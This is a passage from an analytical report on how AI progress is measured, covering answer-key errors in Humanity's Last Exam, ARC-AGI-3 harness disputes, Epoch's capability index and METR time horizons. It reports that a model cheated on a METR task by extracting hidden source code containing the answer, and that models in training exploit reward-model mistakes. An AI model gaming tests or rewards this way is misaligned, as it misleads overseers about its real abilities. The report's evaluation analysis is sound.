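This filter made the first scores very low. OpenAI's o1 was one of the models in the filter, so the finished exam, on which it scored 8.0%, consisted of questions chosen partly because o1 had failed them. It scored above zero because a model's answers vary from run to run. An equally able model that tended to fail different questions would probably have scored higher. o3-mini was not in the filter, so its 13.4% on the text-only questions may exaggerate its advantage over o1. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that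 the low scores are partly by design, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

The filter also lets through questions with wrong answer keys. A question with a correct key survives only when the models get it wrong, but one with a wrong key survives even when they get it right, because their answers don't match the key. Suppose that 4% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key (an invented figure) and that no model ever matched one. All 2,800 would pass and make up 21.5% of the 13,000 survivors. The filter alone would have multiplied the share of wrong keys more than fivefold.

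Human reviewers with graduate degrees in their fields then had to catch the errors. But the organisers did not expect them to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes, which is a short time for questions meant to be at the frontier of a specialist's knowledge.

### How many answers are wrong

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tried its agent on the chemistry and biology questions and noticed errors, according to the discussion *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. It then reviewed those subjects using both human and AI checks. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse judged, based on published research, that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading.

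The organisers responded with a final audit of 300 questions, in which the question writers could answer objections. Experts disagreed with the answer key on an estimated 15.4% of the public set. For biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, a rule Phan and colleagues consider close to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from different rules for flagging questions.

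Phan and colleagues also point out that some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, which outsiders can't easily confirm from the literature. Some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible of the options. Both are reasonable explanations of why experts disagree, but they don't make the exam a better measure. A model can be marked wrong for giving the answer best supported by published research if the expected answer relies on an unpublished laboratory result.

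The exam has also changed, so an early score and a recent one may refer to different questions. An earlier edition had 3,000 questions, according to Scale Labs. The organisers later offered rewards for reports of serious errors, as Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results* announced. They also removed questions that a model could easily look up and promised HLE-Rolling, an edition they would keep updating.

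The most thorough revision so far came from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies the answer, which doesn't affect scores, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answer keys.

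Their test results allow a better estimate. Correcting faulty questions and answers raised GPT-5.2's score on the affected questions by 38.04 points and its score on all text-only questions by 9.95 points. If the other questions stayed the same, the affected questions must be about 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, of the total. The same division gives 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the other two. The share of wrong keys could be lower than 26%, because some repairs only fixed notation in the question, or higher, because some of the 689 uncertain questions probably have wrong keys too.

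The corrections by Zhai and colleagues can also be disputed. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which a fast draft model proposes words and a second model accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the second model should accept if the two models are identical. The original answer was less than always, because chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is correct in theory, though an engineer who had watched the system run might defend the original. AI models also helped to propose and check the corrections, which may have moved some answers towards those that models tend to give, and Alibaba's own model was among those tested. However, human experts made the final decisions, and the corrections did not change the ranking of the models. The repair of FrontierMath also left its ranking largely unchanged.

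### What a score of 61% means

By September 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 had reportedly reached 61.4% on the text-only questions. The obvious reading is that it still fails almost four questions in ten, but that is too harsh if many keys are wrong. Let w be the share of questions with a wrong key. A flawless solver who has never seen the key would lose the point on all of them, so the highest honest score is:

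highest honest score = 1 − w

If a model never matches a wrong key, all its points come from sound questions, and its success rate on those is:

success on sound questions = score / (1 − w)

| Assumed share of wrong keys | Basis | Highest honest score | Success on sound questions at a score of 61.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Key taken at face value | 100% | 61.4% |
| 15.4% | Organisers' audit | 84.6% | 72.6% |
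| 18% | Organisers' audit, biology, chemistry and health only | 82% | 74.9% |
| 26% | Estimate from HLE-Verified scores | 74% | 83.0% |
| 29% | FutureHouse, chemistry and biology only | 71% | 86.5% |

The percentages in the last column are somewhat too high, because models sometimes give the answer in a faulty key. Before the corrections, GPT-5.2 scored 14% on the faulty items in HLE-Verified. If Opus 5.5 did equally well on them, it would have answered 78% of the sound questions correctly, rather than 83%. Applying error rates from chemistry and biology to the whole exam is also a guess.

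Even so, Opus 5.5's score of 61.4% is probably much closer to the top of the usable scale than it looks. If a quarter of the official answers are wrong, it is only about 13 points below the highest score a model could reach without having seen them. Scores could then level off in the low seventies even if AI kept improving. Errors created the same kind of false ceiling on FrontierMath. A score well above the limit would be suspicious, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce many wrong answers unless it has seen them. The questions are public, and the organisers keep a private set to check for this.

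The scores below belong to three separate series, and only scores within one series are comparable.

| Date | Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | Full set | 8.0% |
| January 2025 | o1 | Text only | 7.8% |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | Text only | 13.4% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Text only | 40.4% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Text only | 61.4% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | With tools | 57.2% |
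| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | With tools | 65.0% |

Leaving out the images made little difference to o1's score, but it could matter more for a model that reads diagrams poorly. Tools such as web search change the task more, because a model can look up facts it would otherwise have to know. The table does not show that Opus 5.5 beat Astra.

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025. None of the seven models that Zhai and colleagues tested had done so by February 2026, though Gemini 3 Pro scored 48.2% with the corrected answer key, so faulty questions account for most of the shortfall. Newman hoped for superhuman scores in 2025, but models did not reach them on this exam either. The text-only record has since risen by about 21 points in seven months, which is fast, though slower than progress on FrontierMath.

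The overall score can also make a narrow gain look broad, because the exam weights mathematics heavily. On the text-only questions, o3-mini beat o1 in mathematics (18.6% to 7.4%) but trailed it in the humanities (5.2% to 8.8%). Its higher total was therefore not a sign of the broad progress Newman was looking for. An outsider needs the scores by subject to judge whether a record on HLE reflects broad progress.

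### Whether a model knows when it is wrong

HLE also asks each model to state its confidence in every answer, from 0% to 100%. A well-calibrated model is right half the time when it claims 50% confidence, and nine times in ten when it claims 90%. To measure calibration error, the examiner sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

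calibration error = √(sum over groups of: share of answers in the group × (accuracy − confidence)²)

A model that claims 90% confidence in every answer and gets 8% right has a calibration error of 82 points. The first models had errors of about that size, and o1's was 83 points. They gave wrong answers with great confidence, which is a serious fault for users who can't check the answers.

An overconfident model's calibration error falls as its accuracy improves, even if its confidence stays the same. The same model, still 90% confident in every answer, would have an error of only 50 points if it got 40% right. It is therefore more useful to compare models with similar accuracy. In tests by Zhai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro got 40% of the original text-only questions right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 39%, but their calibration errors were 56 and 40, so Opus 4.6 was considerably less overconfident.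 This doesn't show that its confidence was higher on right answers than on wrong ones, since a model with 39% accuracy would have zero error if its confidence were 39% on every question.

Errors in the answer key also distort calibration error, because a model that is confidently right on a question whose listed answer is wrong looks overconfident. On the items with corrected questions or answers, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28.

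### What closed questions leave out

All HLE questions are closed, meaning each has one definite answer that its author already knows. Reviewers had instructions to reject questions that asked for a proof, an explanation of why something happens or a new theory, because the answers could not be marked automatically. This rules out much of what researchers and other professionals do. A model can score well without deciding which question is worth asking, noticing that a client has described the wrong problem or weighing conflicting sources.

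Phan and colleagues likewise say that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed academic questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own or is AGI. As with FrontierMath, the rise from 8% to 61% favours the fast scenario mainly because it took only 20 months.

### ARC-AGI and its games without instructions

ARC-AGI tests whether a system can learn something new, using tasks that require as little prior knowledge as possible. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The third version, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, replaced these puzzles with simple turn-based games.

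The games come without instructions, so the player must try actions to learn what they do, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation first tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for puzzle skill. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with this baseline, so a model that finishes a game with many wasted actions gets less credit than one that learns quickly.

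ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, but this does not mean that an ordinary person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records of play that the average human tester scored 48%.

The best model at the March launch scored about 0.5%. With the same standard harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% and, on 3 September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%. On the same day, ARC Prize also published a 99.9% score for Astra from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing memory.

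### Why the two harnesses gave different scores

The dispute over the harness had begun before Astra's release. Reasoning models produce private reasoning before each action, and the standard harness discarded that reasoning once the model had acted. It kept a record of the model's past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, and it dropped the oldest part of the record when the total exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI argued that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every turn.

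OpenAI therefore ran Sol on the public games with two changes, which it also uses in its products. The model kept its private reasoning from one action to the next, and when the history grew too long, the system summarised it instead of cutting it off. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. (Its official 7.8% came from a different set of games, most of which the public cannot see.)

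ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses on its semi-private games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the harness adapted to OpenAI's system, at a cost of about $19,000. With the adapted harness, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. With the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning off but only 17.5% at the low reasoning setting, possibly because a model that can't think privately puts more of its thinking into notes that the harness keeps.

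Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which makes the new model look better than it is because the two scores come from different harnesses. The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had made this comparison. But the headline of that correction overstates the harness's role. On the standard harness, switching from Sol to Astra added 55 points. Changing the harness for Astra added another 37.

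OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings OpenAI's customers use, and it considers the benchmark saturated on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. ARC Prize replies that using the same minimal harness for everyone allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games by deciding for itself which notes to keep. ARC Prize will publish both kinds of score from now on, clearly labelled.

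Each is right about a different use of the score. The 99.9% better shows what a customer can do with Astra, since retained reasoning and summaries are part of the product. OpenAI also has a good case that the standard harness was unnatural, because the human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. But measuring progress over time requires a harness that stays the same, so the 62.7% is more useful for that purpose.

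Part of a score can also come from the harness. In another experiment by ARC Prize, Astra could write and run code, and it built a small set of tools for each game, including one that searched for routes through a maze. The human testers had no such help, so ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5, whose official score was about 30%, completed every level with a nearly perfect score. Strands makes the harness and ran the test itself, so its claim deserves less trust than ARC Prize's figures. But if the claim is right, a good harness was enough to bring an older model level with Astra.

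### What the game scores add

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected humans to keep an advantage in learning from few actions, even over systems that could finish the games. About six months later, Astra with the adapted harness needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The test designers' failed prediction is better evidence of fast progress than another record on HLE, particularly because the camps in the wider dispute disagree about whether AI's gains carry over to new tasks.

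The games still differ greatly from most jobs. ARC Prize notes that, unlike much of the real world, they have fixed rules and definite goals, and it says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Developers can practise on the 25 public games and build any number of similar ones, and a program can detect when a player has finished a level. The games are therefore suitable for training on checkable tasks, which also drives progress in the slow scenario.

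Astra's lead also did not extend to HLE, where it reportedly scored 57.2% with tools, compared with 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. If both models answered all 2,500 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so a gap of nearly 8 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Better search tools could explain part of the gap. Astra's lead on ARC-AGI-3 is less certain than Claude's on HLE. Astra led the models that ARC Prize had tested, but Willison noted that the earlier Claude Fable 5 had no published ARC-AGI-3 score when Astra launched, so Astra may not have led all its rivals.

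HLE tests whether a model can recall or find obscure facts and reason from them, while ARC-AGI-3 tests whether it can work out an unfamiliar game. A company can improve one ability faster than the other, so anyone who relied on one test could pick the wrong model for a job or misjudge the pace of progress. Between early 2026 and September, the best scores rose from about 40% to 61% on HLE's text-only questions and from 0.5% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness.

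## Turning scores into a rate of progress

Record scores have recently risen at about 36 percentage points per year on HLE's text-only questions, 80 on Tier 4 of FrontierMath and more than 120 on ARC-AGI-3. These rates differ widely even though a few companies' models made all the gains within about 14 months, so none of them can be the speed of AI progress in general. Telling fast progress from slow requires a scale that outlasts any single test and on which a step means roughly the same at the bottom as at the top. Epoch AI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, have each built one. Both scales show faster progress since 2024, but both rest on assumptions, and METR's gives very uncertain values for the strongest models.

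### Why percentage points mislead

A percentage score has a floor and a ceiling. The weakest language models all score about zero on FrontierMath, even if their abilities differ widely, and random guessing scores about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. Scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath are already near the ceiling, so progress on it will appear to stop even if AI is improving faster than ever.

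Between the floor and the ceiling, the apparent pace depends on which questions the test includes. Suppose that 80 of a test's 100 questions are about equally hard and the other 20 are far harder. Models would score close to zero for years, gain 80 points within a few months and then seem to stall. If the questions were spread evenly from easy to hard, the same models would show steady gains.

When models score near the maximum on a test, researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. As Newman pointed out in Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, this means there is no continuous series of scores from which to draw a long trend line.

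### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which Epoch estimates from many benchmarks together. The method resembles item response theory, which exam designers use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle:

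score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates models of different ability. For a single question, the same formula gives the probability of a right answer.

When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73%, and models two, three and four units above it score 88%, 95% and 98%. The same one-unit gain in ability raises the score by 23 percentage points in the middle of the range but only 3 near the top. Converting scores back to ability removes this distortion.

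Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so a computer starts with the same ability for every model and the same difficulty for every benchmark, then adjusts them all together until the formula reproduces the published scores as closely as possible. Scores from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is, which puts the two on one scale. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Google DeepMind funded the work.

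The zero and the unit of the scale are conventions. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving every a. On the scale of Epoch's public index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150. This 20-point gap can be compared with other gaps on the scale, but it doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more able.

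Epoch has estimated that the best models gained about 15 ECI points a year from April 2024, using data to December 2025, and 14 points a year from September 2024, using data to September 2026. At either rate, a year's progress is nearly three-quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a rate of 0.55 a year in their own units, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-5 scored 0.84 units above the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so one unit equals roughly 24 ECI points and their rate equals about 13 points a year, with an interval from 11 to 16. The estimates are close, but they share much of their data.

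A single number hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The newest benchmarks are also hard to place on the scale because almost no model has done well on them yet. The distances between models depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same shape of curve. A different curve would usually leave the models in much the same order but could stretch or squeeze those distances, so the index is more reliable for ranking models than for deciding whether this year's gain was larger than last year's.

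### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses a more familiar unit, human working time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to the person's working time, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

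Version 1.1 of METR's suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest are single steps that take a person a few seconds, and the longest take more than a working day. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

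The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log h − log t)))

In this formula, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b is the steepness of the curve. This is the formula behind the ECI, with human time in place of an estimated difficulty. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so METR finds the horizon where the fitted curve crosses 50%. If b is 0.7 for each doubling of task length (an invented value), a model with a 60-minute horizon would succeed on 67% of half-hour tasks and 33% of two-hour tasks. Requiring 80% success gives a much shorter horizon.

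The people METR times are new to the project they work on, so they are more like freelancers than experienced employees. Wiblin thinks that someone who knew the software well might finish some tasks in only a tenth of the time. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects more strongly that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. These are serious objections to reading a two-hour horizon as two hours of ordinary work, but they matter less for the rate of progress. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. The rate would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task.

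Time horizons and the ECI are closely related. Ho and colleagues found that a model's ability on their scale predicts the logarithm of its horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). A gain of 0.55 units, one year's progress, multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, so the horizon doubles roughly every four months. A chart where AI improves along a straight line and one where it improves exponentially may therefore show the same progress on different scales.

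### A doubling time from two models

Because horizons grow by multiplication, the usual measure of their pace is the doubling time:

doubling time = days between releases / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

In January 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, a horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, a horizon of 320 minutes. The ratio is 5.33, and its base-2 logarithm is 2.4, so the horizon doubled 2.4 times in 273 days, or once every 113 days. (METR corrected a mistake in its fitting in March 2026, so its later values for some models differ.)

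The individual horizons are much less certain than this calculation suggests. METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5. Growth from 106 to 170 minutes would be 0.68 of a doubling, which gives a doubling time of about 400 days. Growth from 32 to 729 minutes would be 4.5 doublings, or one every 60 days. Both estimates are unlikely to be wrong by so much in opposite directions. If their errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 95% interval for the doubling time is about 70 to 260 days. Over a year, this narrower range still includes anything from less than threefold to nearly fortyfold growth in the horizon.

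Fitting a line through many models reduces the noise, but then the result depends on where the line starts. METR's fits in January 2026 gave these doubling times:

| Start of the trend | Original suite | Version 1.1 | Growth in a year at the version 1.1 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with original values for the oldest models | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
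| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Growth looks faster when the line starts later. This could mean that progress is accelerating, but each model also has more influence on a line fitted to only two years of data. The choice of start date strongly affects forecasts. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extends the trends to tasks that take a person one working month, or 167 hours. It projects that AI will reach them by the end of 2027 if horizons double every four months, and by the end of 2029 if they double every seven. Such tasks are five doublings away from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, so AI would reach them in February 2027 at 89 days per doubling, or in July 2028 at 196 days.

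The new task suite also raised the measured pace of progress, though the models had not changed. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the trend line became steeper. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven systems that METR had measured on both suites. One doubling on the original suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on version 1.1, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. The interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days on the original suite, which includes the long-run figure of 196 days, but 107 to 161 days on version 1.1, which does not. Whether progress since 2023 has been clearly faster than the long-run trend therefore depends on the choice of tasks.

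### Epoch's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each. The first three were a straight line, a line that could change slope once, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The rest were curves that grow steeper over time, including a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a fixed date.

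A flexible curve can pass close to every known point and still predict poorly, so Epoch judged the curves on results that had not been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, measured the errors in its predictions for later models, then added one more result and repeated the process. Epoch decided in advance that its main measure would be the errors over the following six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a burst of frequent releases can look like faster progress.

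Three of the four measures, all but WeirdML, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Performance jumped once when reasoning models appeared in 2024, then rose two to three times as fast as before. Several of the steepening curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate. A single straight line predicted WeirdML best, but a change of pace would be hard to detect there because the index has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. WeirdML's different result may also reflect the kind of task it tests.

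The three positive results are not fully independent, because FrontierMath contributes to both the ECI and the mathematics index, and all three measures lean heavily towards mathematics and programming. Newer benchmarks may also favour the kind of work that reasoning models do best, in which case an index can speed up partly because those benchmarks were added to it.

Epoch's result still makes it hard to argue that AI has kept improving at its 2023 pace in these fields. But it supports a shift to a faster steady pace more than continued acceleration. Newman's slow scenario also includes gains from reasoning models on checkable problems, so the 2024 speedup is only modest evidence against that scenario.

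### The case for levelling off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (February 2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit a plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 leading models and found that growth was steepest on 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

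The way that comparison is set up favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes and chose their curve to make those errors small, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives proportional errors equal weight. A three-minute error is trivial for a model with a horizon of 170 minutes and enormous for one with a horizon of three minutes, but Ge and colleagues count both the same. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and they measured its error on the same models they had used to fit it. They acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable. They say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and that continued exponential growth remains plausible.

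Later models provide a better test. An S-curve of this kind is steepest at half its final height, and this one is steepest around June 2025. On METR's original suite, o3 and Grok 4, which came out shortly before and after that date, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the curve should flatten out at very roughly 200 minutes. METR measured Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, at 289 minutes on the same suite, although its interval started at 110. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on version 1.1, with an interval that started at 5 hours. The new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Even if it raised the plateau by as much, the plateau would be at about 5 hours, the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval. The simple S-curve is therefore probably wrong.

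Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that is harder to dismiss. It multiplies the contribution of the base model by that of reasoning, with each following its own S-curve. In their fit, the base model's contribution grew fastest in November 2024, and reasoning's would grow fastest in June 2026. They also proved, for a simplified version, that a series of such technologies can produce roughly exponential growth as long as new ones keep arriving, followed by a plateau after the last. On this account, the long exponential trend comes from repeated breakthroughs and will end when they stop. Newman's list of signs reflects the same idea, since it includes breakthroughs on a par with reasoning models about once a year.

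METR rejects S-curves because it has seen no slowdown and because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data can greatly shift the estimated plateau. Ge and colleagues' date for the turning point may reflect this instability. But if early data cannot locate a plateau, they cannot rule one out either. Epoch's study doesn't settle the matter, because none of its eight curves levels off, although the two that allowed separate slopes could have shown a slowdown. There is good evidence that progress had not levelled off by early 2026, but little basis for saying how long it will continue.

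### Long tasks, cheating and missing data

A plateau in mid-2026 would have been hard to see, because by then the best models were close to the limit of METR's suite. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. The error in human times for these long tasks could vary with task length, which would distort the measured rate of progress as well as the level. In a February progress report, METR (2026) said that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated. In May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

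The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, for example, was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier. This helped create an impression of sudden acceleration. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real. The two ends are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 14 months of progress at 113 days per doubling.

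The treatment of cheating can make an even larger difference. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
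|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the affected attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these values robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, or about 17 months of progress if each doubling takes 113 days. METR instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That is a reasonable guess, but it assumes the trend that the measurement should have tested.

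METR has since extended its tests to much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, while models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. The full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Continued growth counts somewhat against a turning point in June 2026, though a few months are too short to exclude one. The trend on such tasks may also differ from the trend in ordinary use. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80%-success horizon for real research tasks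 inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but ended up auditing the public data. Of the 62 systems he selected, only seven had both a METR horizon and an estimate of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Developers had kept the compute secret for most of the closed systems, including every one released in 2026, and METR had measured none of the 35 systems in the sample whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders therefore can't reliably estimate how much of the growth in horizons came from larger training runs. This matters to the forecast because a slowdown in spending will slow the progress that depends on it but may not slow progress from better methods.

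The audit also shows that the public picture depends heavily on METR. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's collection, 52, or 73%, came from METR's time-horizon programme. By a standard measure of concentration, that is equivalent to about 1.85 equally large sources. Costa chose the systems for his own purpose and says they are not a complete catalogue, so the exact percentage means little. Still, because these 52 results come from one suite, they don't confirm a trend independently of one another. If METR's long tasks happen to suit AI, that bias affects all the recent results at once.

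### What one release can show

Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI for its Claude models. Wiblin reports that the scores had risen steadily for two years before Claude Mythos Preview appeared in 2026. That model seemed to bring six months of progress in three, a pace at which AGI would arrive in half the expected time. But progress returned to its old rate over the next two months, while Anthropic developed its successor, Mythos 5, even though the company's staff were using Mythos heavily in their research. Wiblin attributes the jump to the model's unusual size, rumoured to be about five times that of its predecessors. Greater size could raise scores once without a lasting change of pace.

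An observer could get three different rates of progress from these two releases, depending on the period measured. Progress was twice as fast as usual up to Mythos Preview and normal from there to Mythos 5. Over the whole five months, it was 1.6 times as fast as usual, because eight months' worth of progress arrived in five. A single jump and a lasting acceleration are almost indistinguishable until several more models appear.

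METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three unreleased models that were better than any the public had seen, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The public models alone could still be read as showing one jump at Mythos and no other change of pace, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but the unreleased models do not fit that reading. The return to trend that Wiblin saw in July was therefore as weak a basis for a conclusion as the jump.

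METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. The index covers tasks that are easy to check. METR warns that the index may overstate the real improvement and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

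Even if the estimate is right, a doubled pace is consistent with Newman's slow scenario, in which AI tools also double the speed of researchers. A doubling this early fits the fast scenario better, though, and a pace that kept rising well beyond double would be very hard to reconcile with the slow one.

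## Checking for gains beyond mathematics and coding

The measures that show faster progress since 2024 mostly cover mathematics and programming, where AI does very well in both of Newman's scenarios. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to verify. A clear gain in a field where results can't be checked automatically is therefore better evidence of fast progress than another record on FrontierMath.

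Breadth also matters more than height for the economic outcome. If AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest of the job limits the gain, a relation that engineers call Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI can take over and s is the speed-up on that share. In Newman's example from *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, AI can help with half of a person's work. Making that half ten times faster speeds up the whole job 1.8 times, and even making it a thousand times faster wouldn't quite double the speed of the whole job. Extending the tenfold gain to 90% of the work would speed up the job 5.3 times.

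### Why training favours checkable work

A program can check millions of attempts at mathematics problems against stored answers and reward the correct ones. Marketing has no comparable check, because a company would wait months for the result of a single campaign and then struggle to tell how much the campaign had contributed to sales.

When a task has no stored answer, developers usually train a second model, the reward model, on people's preferences between responses and use its scores as the reward. The model in training may then learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of improving. *Writing-Zero* (2025), which tries to apply training methods from mathematics to creative writing, says rule-based rewards reduce this problem. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, models trained without an automatic check still tended to write fluent but low-quality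 text.

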